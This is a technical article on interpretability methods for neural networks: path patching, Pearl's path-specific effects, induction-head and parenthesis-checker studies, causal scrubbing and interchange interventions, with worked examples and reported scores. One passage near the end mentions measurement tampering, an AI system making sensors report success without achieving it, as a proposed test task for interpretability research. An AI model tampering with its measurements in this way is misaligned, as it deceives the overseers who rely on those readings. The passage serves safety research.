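$$G_H(x_r, x_c) = G_T(x_0, \dots, x_3), \qquad x_i = \begin{cases} x_r & \text{if path } i \text{ is in } P \\ x_c & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

All the unimportant paths share one replacement input. If the hypothesis is right, the output should be the same as $G(x_r)$.

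Suppose a researcher thinks that both layers matter but that $f_1$ makes no use of what $f_0$ writes. This can easily happen in a transformer, where a later layer may read a different part of the residual stream. Only the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ is unimportant, so the test computes

$$G_T(x_r, x_r, x_r, x_c) = f_1\big(f_0(x_c) + x_r\big) + f_0(x_r) + x_r.$$

In this run, the output receives $f_0$'s value on the reference input, while $f_1$ receives $f_0$'s value on the replacement input. A set of nodes can't express this claim, because a node is either in the set or out of it. Someone who can only choose nodes would have to keep both layers, and therefore the connection between them.

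To illustrate the difference, suppose the residual stream holds three numbers, and the output is the third. Layer $f_0$ adds the first number to the third, and layer $f_1$ adds the second to the third. The reference input (3, 5, 0) gives an output of 8, and the replacement input (1, 2, 0) gives 3.

| What supposedly doesn't matter | Output | Distance from 8 | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
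| Everything | 3 | 5 | 0% |
| The node $f_1$ | 5 | 3 | 40% |
| The node $f_0$ | 6 | 2 | 60% |
| Only the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ | 8 | 0 | 100% |

Both claims about a whole node fail, but the claim about the path is exactly right. It also implies that the two layers work independently.

Edges would have been enough for this small network, but not for larger ones. If components $a$ and $b$ both feed $m$, which feeds $c$ and $d$, a researcher may believe that only the routes $a \to m \to c$ and $b \to m \to d$ matter. But a circuit containing the four edges of those routes also contains $a \to m \to d$. In the treeified graph, $m$ has separate copies for $c$ and $d$, so the researcher can give the unwanted route the replacement input.

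Path patching can isolate individual paths, but a network contains a very large number of them. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, a path can go through one of 12 attention heads or bypass them all, and then go through the MLP or bypass it. That gives 26 options per layer and $26^{12}$ paths in total, or roughly $10^{17}$, even without distinguishing between token positions. Researchers avoid building the full tree of paths. With only two inputs, many branches are identical, so the software computes each repeated term once.

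### The unexplained effect and the total effect

On real networks the output of a useful hypothesis almost never matches exactly. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that insisting on an exact match would mean shrinking the dataset severely or calling nearly everything important. They measure the size of the mismatch instead, using the average unexplained effect from the previous section. With $\delta$ as the distance between outputs and $D$ as a distribution over pairs of reference and replacement inputs, its value for a hypothesis $H$ is

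$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c) \sim D}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\big].$$

The baseline for this measure is the average total effect:

$$\mathrm{ATE} = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c) \sim D}\big[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G(x_c)\big)\big].$$

If no path is important, every copy of the input is $x_c$. Then $G_H(x_r, x_c) = G_T(x_c, \dots, x_c) = G(x_c)$, and the unexplained effect equals the total effect. So the ATE is the score of the empty hypothesis, and the AUE is what remains of it once the researcher has named some important paths. The difference between them is the part that the paths account for. Dividing by the total gives

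$$\text{proportion explained} = \frac{\mathrm{ATE} - \mathrm{AUE}(H)}{\mathrm{ATE}} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}(H)}{\mathrm{ATE}},$$

which is the share explained from the previous section, with the baseline now following from the procedure itself.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest using the maximum error instead of the average when rare failures matter. They also point out that a cluster of large errors may mean the network has a separate mechanism for those inputs, which is worth investigating on its own.

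### Pearl's path-specific effects

The idea of an effect along selected paths comes from the study of causation. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first presented in 2001) uses a contraceptive pill as an example. The pill may cause thrombosis directly, but it also prevents pregnancies, which make thrombosis more likely. One can find the direct effect by comparing women while holding pregnancy fixed. The indirect effect is harder to define because the direct route has no variable to hold fixed.

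Pearl's solution is to change what each mechanism receives, without fixing any variable for the whole system. Take a system in which $X$ affects $Z$ and $W$, $Z$ affects $W$ and $Y$, and $W$ affects $Y$. The aim is to measure the effect of changing $X$ from $x^*$ to $x$ along the route $X \to Z \to W \to Y$ only. Neither $Z$ nor $W$ can stay constant, since the effect has to pass through both. Leaving out the noise terms, Pearl writes

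$$z = f_Z(x), \qquad w = f_W(z, x^*), \qquad y = f_Y(z^*, w),$$

where $z^*$ is the value that $Z$ would have had under $x^*$. So $W$ receives the new value of $Z$ while $Y$ receives the old one, just as $f_0$ had two values in the two-layer network.

In path patching terms, $x^*$ is the reference input and $x$ is the replacement input. Pearl's selected paths are the ones the interpretability researcher considers unimportant, because the input changes along those paths. The AUE is therefore the average size of the path-specific effect of everything left out of the explanation. Pearl's definition selects edges, so it has the limitation described above for routes that share a component. *Counterfactual Graphical Models for Longitudinal Mediation Analysis with Unobserved Confounding* (2012) defines the effect for a given set of directed paths, with any number of causes and outcomes.

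In medicine these quantities are often impossible to measure, because they require knowing how the same patient would do both with and without the treatment. Pearl notes that even the three-step effect above can't generally be worked out from data. Researchers can measure these quantities in a neural network because it gives the same result every time, and they can run it on both inputs and combine the activations however they like. Path-specific effects are therefore arguably better suited to neural networks than to the patients and job applicants Pearl defined them for.

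### The induction study, from 28.2% to 73.5%

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested the method on the standard account of induction, in which a previous-token head works with an induction head. Their model had two layers of eight attention heads each and no MLPs. Based on attention patterns, head 0.0 (layer 0, head 0) appeared to be a previous-token head, and heads 1.5 and 1.6 appeared to be induction heads. They used the first 300 tokens of each of 100,000 texts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, none of which the model had seen in training.

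Distance here is the absolute difference in log loss at each token. The baseline is the narrow one from the previous section. It disrupts only the paths through the two induction heads and has an average difference of 0.702 per token.

One of their examples is a song lyric that contains "I missed you so bad" and then "I missed you so". After the first "so" the model predicts "much", and after the second it correctly predicts "bad". The simplest account of the second prediction makes a claim about each kind of input to the induction heads:

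- The value at "bad" depends only on the token "bad", which the head reads straight from the input. This claim alone explains 64.1%.
- The query at the second "so" depends only on that token, again read straight from the input. This explains 48.7%.
- The key at "bad" depends only on what the previous-token head wrote there. This explains about 53%.

Each of these tests restricts one kind of input and leaves the other two intact. With all three restrictions in place, the proportion explained is 28.2%. The researchers then enlarged the hypothesis three times. The unexplained effects in the table follow from the percentages and the baseline of 0.702.

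| Hypothesis | What it adds | Proportion explained | Unexplained effect per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | – | 28.2% | 0.504 |
| Positional | Copies of the same tokens that pass through layer 0 heads | 48.6% | 0.361 |
| Long | A window of three recent tokens for queries and keys | 55.2% | 0.314 |
| Final | The token at the attended position, for the keys of head 1.5 | 73.5% | 0.186 |

The positional refinement came from examining the layer 0 heads. Several of them attend strongly to their own position, so part of their output is a transformed copy of the current token. The induction heads could have learned to read this copy as well as the original. Allowing them to read both raised the proportion for the values to 86.2% and for the queries to 72.6%. The proportion for the keys rose only slightly, to 55.8%. The version for the keys had also cut off all tokens before the immediately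 preceding one, and the weak result suggested that those tokens were useful.

Head 0.6 was a possible explanation because it spreads its attention over several recent tokens. This could help an induction head match a longer pattern, continuing "A1 A2 B … A1 A2" with "B". The researchers restored the paths from recent tokens and found that a window of three was the shortest that worked well. The gain was modest, from 48.6% to 55.2%.

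By now the hypothesis contained every path that should matter for induction, and it still left almost half of the effect unexplained. To find out why, the researchers looked at individual tokens. Path patching attribution fixes one text $x_r$, whose next token is $y_r$, and averages only over replacement inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x_c}\big[L\big(G_H(x_r, x_c),\, y_r\big) - L\big(G(x_r),\, y_r\big)\big].$$

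The measure doesn't take an absolute value, so its sign shows whether the omitted paths helped or hurt the prediction. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, omitting these paths through head 1.5 raised the loss on later occurrences of words such as "Newport". This happens even when the text around the repeated word doesn't match, so induction can't account for it. The method also revealed a case where induction hurt the prediction. The article mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. At the second "Newport", the full model predicts "Folk", while the patched model has a lower loss on "Jazz" because it is worse at induction.

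Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues concluded that head 1.5 also does what they call parroting: once a word has appeared, the head raises the predicted probability that it will appear again, whatever precedes it. The head could do this by attending to earlier tokens in proportion to how often such tokens repeat, and then copying them. To check, the researchers scored the long hypothesis on two subsets of tokens, one where induction helps and one where the next token is an uncommon word that has already appeared. Measured against baselines specific to this experiment, the hypothesis left 0.219 of 0.907 unexplained on the induction subset and 0.777 of 1.444 on the repeats, so it explained 76% and 46% respectively. When they let the keys of head 1.5 depend on the token at the attended position, as parroting requires, the overall proportion explained rose by 18.3 percentage points.

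The initial score of 28.2% covers everything the two heads do to the loss on ordinary web text, and a good part of that turned out not to be induction. The score is therefore not a test of the standard account of induction alone. Elhage and colleagues had also said that more complex versions of the mechanism were possible, and the first two refinements are of that kind. The low score was most useful as a reason to keep looking, but it took attribution to show where. However, the final hypothesis is much larger than the initial one, and the formula does not penalize the extra paths.

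### Larger models, single paths and looser variants

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues scaled the method up to GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, in an experiment on prompts containing numbers. Later work has mostly concerned how much computation the search takes and what counts as a "path".

Path patching takes a lot of computation because each candidate sender needs several runs of the model for each set of receivers. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) reduced this by first pruning the attention heads. They scored every head with two measures that take little computation, one of which favours heads whose activations differ between the reference and replacement prompts. They then ran an automated form of path patching on the remaining heads. Across five tasks and four models, the largest being Qwen2.5-7B, this saved between 60% and 93% of the computation.

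The accelerated search doesn't find the same circuits as the full search. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the full search found 21 heads that preserve 97.0% of the logit difference when all other heads run on the replacement prompt. The accelerated search found 19 heads that preserve 82.5%. On a task where Qwen2.5-7B has to complete a date range with a later year, the full search found 34 heads, under 5% of the total, with a score of 79.3%. The accelerated search found 62 heads with a score of 79.4%, but missed about a third of the 34. Averaged over all tasks and models, the full search scored 76.0% and the accelerated search 70.4%. Since different sets of heads can reach nearly the same score, there is reason to be careful about calling either set "the" circuit.

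Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, object that most methods said to trace paths actually score edges. When a researcher patches the edge between two components and lets the rest of the network run, the change spreads along every later route, and the score combines the effects of all those routes. Chen, Yang and colleagues have a related objection to building circuits by ablating parts one at a time, which they think loses the dependencies between connected components. They extract linear chains of components, which they call skill paths.

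Brunello and colleagues isolate a path by passing a change along it. In the two-layer network, the path through $f_0$ and then $f_1$ takes two steps:

$$\Delta_0 = f_0(x_c) - f_0(x_r), \qquad \Delta_1 = f_1\big(f_0(x_r) + x_r + \Delta_0\big) - f_1\big(f_0(x_r) + x_r\big).$$

Adding $\Delta_1$ to the normal output gives $f_1(f_0(x_c) + x_r) + f_0(x_r) + x_r$, the same output the treeified graph gives when only that path takes the replacement input. Their objection therefore applies to edge patching but not to the general method of 2023. They add an automatic search that starts at the logits and extends a path backwards only while its effect stays above a threshold. This relies on the assumption that a complete path matters no more than its final stretch. The search should work unless several paths with the same ending cancel one another, in which case it could drop all of them too early.

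On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the search recovered 97.5% of the nodes in the circuit that Wang and colleagues had found by hand, but only 47.6% of the edges. A public benchmark scores circuits by how far their behavior is from the full model's, with zero as the best score. On the same task and model, the version with replacement inputs scored 0.02, level with the best method in the comparison. On Qwen2.5 it scored 0.57, against 0.72 for a random circuit and 0.01 for the best method. Brunello and colleagues suspect that the search covers too few paths in Qwen2.5, which is deeper and has many more of them.

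Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied how five models choose each step of a logical argument. One of them, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is the largest model in these studies, with 30 billion parameters. Their variant of path patching corrupts a sender head, records how a later head's activation changes, and patches only that change into a clean run. Unlike Wang and colleagues, they don't freeze the other components, so the sender's influence may have passed through other heads and MLPs before reaching the receiver. They acknowledge this and ask readers to treat the arrows in their diagrams as causal dependencies, not as verified direct connections. The score also favours receivers with a strong effect of their own. Their most striking result came from patching heads rather than paths. In Llama-3.1-8B, patching 30 of the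 1,024 heads restored nearly all of the logit difference for choosing a premise or a rule, and 60–85% for deciding when to stop adding premises.

Other recent work keeps the stricter form. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) restores all downstream activations to their original values to isolate a component's direct effect. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies path patching outside language, to a network that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. Four of the six heads in its circuit had negative direct effects over 2,000 test cases. In the IOI circuit, a negative effect marks a head that pushes against the right answer. The jet-tagger paper instead proposes that these heads depend on a signal from another head, and that transplanting one of them without that signal produces a mismatch that harms performance. The sign of a direct effect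 alone therefore doesn't reveal a head's role.

### Where the behaviour is, but not what the parts compute

Path patching locates a behaviour, but its score depends only on which paths receive the reference input, so describing what those paths compute requires other evidence. Wang and colleagues called certain heads name movers after checking that they copy names in general. For over 95% of names, the head's output, converted to logits, put the copied name among the top five tokens, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The parroting interpretation likewise relied on attention patterns and narrower datasets as well as the patching results.

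Tracing routes can take a lot of work even in a small model, as Tang, Lake and Jazayeri (2025) show in *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization*. Their transformer has two encoder and two decoder layers. It learns from examples in the prompt which colour each symbol stands for and how a function rearranges symbols, then applies both to a new question. It gets 98% of unseen cases right. One decoder head attends to the colour that the model is about to produce. To find what determines this head's keys, the researchers held its queries fixed, ablated all but one of the encoder heads, and measured how often the decoder head still attended to the right token. They then patched longer chains, from one encoder head to the values of another and on to the decoder head's keys, while ablating the other direct routes to those keys.

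This showed them a route through three heads, but not what information it carries. They guessed that it carries each symbol's position in the question. When they plotted the first encoder head's outputs, the points clustered by position, and the same clusters appeared at the next head and in the decoder head's keys. Ablating the first encoder head, together with another that does a similar job, destroyed the clusters at the later heads. The patching scores alone would have been equally consistent with a route that carried the symbol's identity.

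## Causal scrubbing: testing what each part represents

Causal scrubbing, the method behind the "loss recovered" score, can test a claim about what a route carries, such as a symbol's position. If a head carries only the symbol's position, its activation on any other input with a symbol in that position should work just as well. The researcher swaps in such an activation and checks whether the model still answers correctly. Redwood Research designed the method to make as many of these swaps as an explanation allows, in every part of the network at once.

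### Two graphs and a map

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing has three parts, $(G, I, c)$:

- $G$ is the model's computational graph, including the step that calculates the loss or whatever else measures the behaviour. Researchers may rewrite this graph in a more convenient form, as long as its output stays the same on every input in the dataset.
- $I$ is the interpretation, a second graph whose nodes compute things a person can understand, such as whether a number is above 3.
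- $c$ maps each node of $I$ to the node of $G$ that supposedly does the same job. No two nodes of $I$ share a partner, and wherever $I$ has an edge, $G$ must have one between the partners.

Any node of $G$ without a partner in $I$ is supposedly unimportant.

Each node of $I$ sorts the dataset into classes of inputs on which the node has the same value. The test is whether the activations of the node's partner are interchangeable within a class. The map doesn't specify how an activation encodes its meaning, and interchangeability is a weaker claim than the one researchers usually have in mind. For example, "above 3" and "not above 3" sort the inputs into the same two classes, so the test can't show which of them a component computes.

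### Scrubbing one input by hand

Redwood Research illustrates the algorithm with a model whose inputs are three numbers and a true-or-false label. Components A, B and C each read all three numbers. D reads A, B and C and gives the answer, and the behaviour is the log loss of that answer. According to the hypothesis, A represents whether the first number is above 3, B represents whether the second is, D represents whether at least one of those two numbers is, and neither C nor the third number matters.

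The algorithm starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each important node, it draws a random input that matches the current reference on what the node should represent. That input then becomes the reference for everything further upstream. For example, suppose the reference input is (5, 6, 7), with the label "true". D should represent "at least one is above 3", so any input with at least one number above 3 can replace the reference. The algorithm might draw (8, 0, 4).

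From here on, the components that feed D have to match (8, 0, 4) instead of the original reference. The first number in (8, 0, 4) is above 3 and the second is not, which gives the draws in the middle column below. The algorithm then goes back one more step. A should use only the first number, so it keeps the 6 from its draw and takes its other two numbers from a random input, here (3, 8, 2). Similarly, B keeps the 3 from its draw and takes its other two numbers from (9, 4, 0).

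| Component | What the draw must match | Draw | What the component runs on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First number above 3 | (6, 2, 9) | (6, 8, 2) |
| B | Second number not above 3 | (1, 3, 5) | (9, 3, 0) |
| C | Nothing | (2, 7, 1) | (2, 7, 1) |

Finally, D runs on these three activations, and the loss measures how far its output is from the reference label. The model has received none of the reference input's own numbers. On the reference input, both A and B would have indicated a number above 3, but now only A does. If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs "true". The researcher repeats this for many reference inputs and compares the average loss with the full model's.

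Now suppose the model uses a threshold of 3 for both numbers and is always right, but the researcher thinks that A's threshold is 5. If each number is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, the scrubbed model is wrong on 10.7% of inputs. All the errors come from the 24% of inputs on which neither number exceeds its supposed threshold. The first number in these inputs may be a 4 or a 5, which is above A's actual threshold but not above the supposed one. Shuffled answers would be wrong on 26.9% of inputs, so the incorrect hypothesis still closes 60% of the accuracy gap between shuffled answers and the original model.

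Path patching is the special case of causal scrubbing in which every node of $I$ computes the identity, so that its value is the entire input, and all the unimportant paths share one random input. Two different inputs then never fall into the same class, so the only permitted replacement on an important path is the reference input itself. In the example, A would run on the reference input's 5 and two random numbers. The test would come out the same whatever A does with the 5, so it could not reveal the wrong threshold.

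How strict causal scrubbing is therefore depends on how finely the interpretation divides the model. If $I$ has just one node for the whole model, which computes the correct answer, the algorithm can swap only outputs on inputs with the same answer. The average loss stays the same, and the hypothesis scores 100% without any claim about the model's interior. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* lists as one of the method's failures that it can't detect whether a hypothesis is specific enough. In a comment on that post, a reader gives an example of what a finer division adds. If the interpretation splits quicksort into several nodes, the test will fail on a model that uses merge sort, even though both algorithms give the same output.

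### The parenthesis checker: 93% down to 72%

*Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes two experiments in detail. In one, a small transformer with three layers of two heads each decides whether a string of up to 40 parentheses is balanced. Its loss on random strings is only 0.0003.

Based on earlier work, the researchers thought the model makes two checks. The counting check tests whether the string starts with an open parenthesis and contains equal numbers of open and closed ones. The depth check tests whether the nesting depth, counted from right to left, stays at zero or above. The string "())(()" passes the counting check but fails the depth check.

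Their broadest hypothesis is that heads 1.0 and 2.0 send the result of the counting check directly to the output, head 2.1 sends the result of the depth check, and nothing else matters. Each scrubbed run uses five strings. The reference string supplies only the label. Heads 1.0 and 2.0 each run on their own string that matches the reference on the counting check, head 2.1 runs on a string that matches the reference on the depth check, and everything else runs on a random string.

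The first version of this hypothesis left out the condition that the string starts with an open parenthesis, and it recovered 88% of the loss. Adding the condition raised this to 93%. Chan and colleagues remark that they could not have told from the 88% alone that anything was missing. As with the wrong threshold above, replacing the true feature with a strongly correlated one reduces the recovered loss only slightly.

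They then refined the hypothesis in two separate ways. One refinement specifies that heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from the position of the first parenthesis, where head 0.0 has written the proportion of open parentheses in the string. The other splits the input to head 2.1 by position, with a separate depth check at each position.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
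| Full model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Three heads deliver the two checks | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus the source of the count | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| The same three heads, plus depth by position | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Three heads with both refinements | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The score falls because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, which creates more chances for small errors to affect the output. With both refinements, a single run can combine 51 different strings, 42 of them feeding head 2.1. A negative depth at any position makes a string unbalanced, so one misleading activation can flip the answer. If each of 40 positions had an independent 2% chance of falsely signaling a negative depth, more than half of the runs on balanced strings would contain at least one false signal.

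Something similar happened when the researchers first tried to split the depth check, which recovered 77%. The average loss on balanced strings was 3.61. Part of the problem was that head 0.0 pays some attention to earlier positions, whereas under the hypothesis it attends only to later ones. Correcting the proportion for this raised the score to 84%.

The refinement about the count also required a way to test a claim about a continuous quantity. Head 0.0 writes one vector, $h_{\text{open}}$, for open parentheses and another, $h_{\text{close}}$, for closed ones, and they point in almost exactly opposite directions. If a proportion $p$ of the parentheses is open, the head's output should be roughly

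$$\phi(p) = (2p - 1)\,\frac{h_{\text{open}} - h_{\text{close}}}{2}.$$

The real output equals the approximation $\phi(p)$ plus an error term. Chan and colleagues rewrote the graph as this sum, treated only $\phi(p)$ as important, and replaced the error term with its value on random strings. The score stayed at 88%, which is decent evidence that the approximation captures what the later heads use.

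The 88% recovery is weaker evidence that head 0.0 matters much here. As a control, the researchers replaced the head's output in these paths with its output on a random string, and the model still recovered 84%. Only four of the 88 percentage points depend on getting the information from head 0.0 right. A hypothesis can therefore score highly as a whole even when there is little evidence for one of its parts.

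The raw losses show the earlier problem with shuffled labels. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a constant forecast that gives every string a 26% chance of being balanced has a loss of 0.57. The full hypothesis has a loss of 1.22. Measured from the constant forecast, its score is about −113% instead of 72%, and the hypothesis that scored 84% is also below zero. But the scrubbed model is right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". So the full hypothesis preserves some information about the answer, but the scrubbed model is confident even when it is wrong.

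### Induction: 35% up to 86%

The other experiment uses a two-layer model with the same layout as the one in the path patching study, and its previous-token and induction heads have the same numbers. Chan and colleagues measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to improve on a prediction from the current token alone. They didn't check whether induction would help in each particular text. Feeding an unrelated text to the induction heads raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the scores are shares of this 0.053 increase.

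The initial hypothesis was the standard account of induction, as in the path patching study.

| Hypothesis | Values only | Queries only | Keys only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 90% | 51% | 79% | 35% |
| All layer 0 heads contribute, with attention patterns from another text | 97% | 76% | 86% | 62% |
| Queries and keys use three recent tokens | 97% | 87% | 91% | 76% |
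| Three heads that attend to repeated tokens act as if they attend to the current one | 97% | 97% | 91% | 86% |

The researchers described the first experiment to some of the people who had done earlier work on induction heads and asked them to guess the result. Their guesses were roughly right, so the 35% figure did not much surprise specialists, who already expected the textbook account to leave out a good deal.

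In the last row, Chan and colleagues accepted a score five percentage points lower in exchange for a more specific explanation. Three heads in layer 0 often attend to earlier copies of the current token, for instance from one "Democratic" back to all the previous ones. Letting these heads and the previous-token head run normally for the queries and keys had given a score of 91%, but explained little about what they do. In layer 0, however, a head computes the same value for every copy of a token, so attending to a copy has the same effect as attending to the current token. They therefore split each of the three heads' outputs into what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, plus a remainder, which they scrubbed.

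The hypotheses in the table make no claims about classes, so they are close to path patching. A final refinement adds such a claim by sorting positions into typical and atypical ones. The atypical positions are those where the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as after "a" or "an", after curly quotation marks, and at a full stop. The researchers let the head's attention pattern come from any text with the same type at that position. This raised the score to 89%, even though the hypothesis treats some different behaviors as the same. For example, the head looks two tokens back after "a" but only one back at a full stop.

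The 86% can't be compared directly with the 73.5% that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached with path patching. They used every token in their texts, while Chan and colleagues selected the tokens where induction was most likely to be useful. Causal scrubbing also compares average losses, whereas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues averaged the absolute difference at each token.

Suppose there are only two tokens, and disrupting the induction heads raises the loss by 0.8 on one and lowers it by 0.6 on the other. The average loss rises by 0.1, but the average absolute change is 0.7. If a hypothesis leaves the loss 0.3 too high on one token and 0.3 too low on the other, it scores 100% under the causal scrubbing formula and 57% under the path patching formula. The real baselines were 0.053 for the average change and 0.702 for the average absolute change. Telling how much of the gap between 86% and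 73.5% comes from the explanations themselves would require rerunning one hypothesis under both formulas on the same tokens.

### Predicting how the output should change

Causal scrubbing makes only swaps that should leave the behaviour unchanged. Researchers working on causal abstraction also make swaps that should change the output, and use the interpretation to predict the new output. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the basic operation, called an interchange intervention. The researcher runs the network on a base input $b$, but replaces one component's activation with the one it has on a source input $s$, then makes the corresponding change to the interpretation and compares its output with the network's.

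The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of pairs for which the outputs match. For a variable $V$ of the interpretation and a set $X$ of possible inputs,

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|X|^2}\sum_{b \in X}\sum_{s \in X}\mathbf{1}\big[\,I(b;\,V \leftarrow s) = G(b;\,c(V) \leftarrow s)\,\big],$$

where the arrow means that the variable or component takes the value it has on $s$. The bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. With large sets of inputs, researchers estimate the accuracy from a random sample of pairs.

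Geiger and colleagues illustrate the score with a tiny network that computes "and". Its inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 0 or 1, and its two hidden units are

$$h_1 = 0.45x_1 + 0.05x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.05x_1 + 0.5x_2.$$

The network answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1. The sum is 1.05 when both inputs are 1 and at most 0.55 otherwise, so all four answers are correct. The natural interpretation is that $h_1$ represents $x_1$, $h_2$ represents $x_2$, and the output combines them.

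If the base input is (0, 1) and the source input is (1, 0), the interpretation predicts that overwriting $h_1$ with its source value will make the output "true", because the output now combines a 1 from the source with a 1 from the base. In the network, however, the sum is 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95, and the output is "false". With 16 ordered pairs of inputs and two hidden units, there are 32 possible interventions. The interpretation predicts the output correctly for 26 of them, an accuracy of 81.25%.

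All six failures occur because each hidden unit also picks up a little of the other input, and the network gets above 1 only when both of these leaks of 0.05 are present. On the four ordinary inputs, both leaks are present whenever the answer should be "true", so testing the network's behaviour on those inputs would never reveal the dependence. Geiger and colleagues use failed interventions as training data. In this example, a single training update on one failed intervention raised the accuracy to 100% without changing any of the four answers.

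The 81.25% accuracy is not measured against an uninformed baseline. A network that always answered "false" would match the interpretation on 24 of the 32 interventions, or 75%. Causal scrubbing does use a baseline, which is how well the network scores when its answers are shuffled. If all four inputs are equally common, the scrubbed version of the original network also gives the right answer 81.25% of the time, because it too combines hidden units from separate inputs. Shuffled answers would be right 62.5% of the time. So with accuracy in place of loss, the same interpretation closes only half of the gap between 62.5% and 100%.

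*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) also points out that causal scrubbing uses the interpretation only to choose which inputs to draw, and never intervenes on the interpretation itself. This matters when a researcher wrongly includes a component that does nothing and gives it a role in the interpretation. Causal scrubbing replaces the component's activation with another from the same class, which has no effect on the output, so the score doesn't fall. An interchange intervention can instead bring in an activation from a different class. The interpretation then predicts a new output, but the network's output stays the same, and the mismatch lowers the accuracy.

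The extent of the difference is less clear. In the discussion under the Redwood Research post, a researcher working on a related method first described the two approaches as different implementations of fundamentally the same idea. The researcher later decided that the types of intervention differ more than that, partly because causal scrubbing gives each path its own copy of the input, but was still unsure how often the two methods would disagree about a real hypothesis.

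### Exact matches and a growing number of paths

Causal scrubbing allows a swap only when two inputs have exactly the same value at the relevant node of the interpretation. This is awkward for continuous quantities. If a component represents temperature, an activation for 20.1 degrees should be a good replacement for one at 20.0, but the algorithm doesn't allow it. Redwood Research acknowledges that it is inconsistent to require exact matches while accepting hypotheses that recover well under 100% of the loss.

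The researchers also tried a generalized version in which a hypothesis assigns different probabilities to different swaps. This makes the space of hypotheses continuous, so an optimizer can search it by gradient descent. They left some conceptual questions open, including how to combine two hypotheses into one.

Very specific features cause another problem, because the dataset may contain no other input that matches. Redwood Research gives the example of a text with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular last name at three other positions. There is probably only one such text on the web. The algorithm can then draw only the reference input, so nothing changes and the claim passes without being tested. Researchers should therefore indicate, alongside the score, how many different inputs were available for each swap. They can avoid the problem if they can generate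 new inputs with the required property.

Finally, causal scrubbing can take a lot of computation, because the algorithm visits a node once for every path from that node to the output. The developers confirmed in the discussion that the number of visits can grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. An interpretation with ten layers of four nodes, each connected to every node in the next layer, has more than a million paths. Causal scrubbing makes fresh draws along each path, so the software can't reuse results across branches as easily as in path patching. The interpretation of the parenthesis checker was small enough for Chan and colleagues to do 2,000 scrubbed runs per hypothesis.

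### Should explanations have to be useful?

One early commenter on the Redwood Research post liked the method but worried that it set the bar too high for what counts as a real circuit. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's developers, came to a different conclusion. His comment doubting the percentages left open whether explanations of this quality are good enough for making AI systems safe, or so incomplete as to be "basically useless".

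In a later review, Shlegeris described the project's main contribution as negative results. The low scores were one reason the group stopped working on interpretability a few months after getting them. Shlegeris did not think anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy, or ever would. If that is right, measuring faithfulness well matters little.

Shlegeris now wanted to replace faithfulness scores with downstream tasks. One suggested task is detecting measurement tampering, where an AI system makes the sensors indicate success without achieving it. Another is weak-to-strong generalization, where a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one. Chan and colleagues had also recommended downstream tests, such as predicting behaviour on unfamiliar data, but as a supplement to causal scrubbing.

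A reply to the review argued that the method had been more useful than Shlegeris allowed. Its author had applied their own version to published explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and the explanations held up quite well. Other researchers had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to two public interpretability challenges. The reply agreed with Shlegeris that the method had seen limited use partly because it kept showing explanations to be unfaithful. Shlegeris had added that it is also moderately annoying to implement.

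These successes are consistent with the review because they all involve toy or very small models. They show that causal scrubbing can give a high score when a compact and accurate explanation exists, so the low scores elsewhere are not simply the result of an impossible standard. Larger models may or may not have such explanations, and a downstream task wouldn't necessarily show which is true. For example, a tampering detector could work well by picking up a single reliable signal in the activations, even if nobody could explain how the model produces it.

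## How the choice of replacement inputs changes the score

Path patching and causal scrubbing both need a resampling rule that specifies which inputs can supply replacement activations and which components must take theirs from the same input. This rule is part of the claim under test. If a head looks unimportant when its activations come from other prompts with the same template, the researcher learns that the model doesn't need the head's information about how those prompts differ. The head may still be essential for something that all the prompts have in common.

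### What each kind of ablation removes

In an invented example, a head writes the number 5 on IOI prompts if the answer is the first name in the sentence and 3 if it is the second. On ordinary text it writes a number close to 0. To later components, a value well above 0 indicates that a name comes next, and whether the value is 5 or 3 indicates which name. On the reference prompt, the head writes 5.

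| Ablation | Replacement | Signal that a name comes next | Signal for which name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Removed | Removed |
| Mean over IOI prompts | 4 | Kept | Removed |
| Noise | 5 plus a random error | Blurred | Blurred |
| Resampling from IOI prompts | 3 or 5 | Kept | Taken from another prompt |
| Optimal | The constant that does the least damage | Kept if it helps | Removed |

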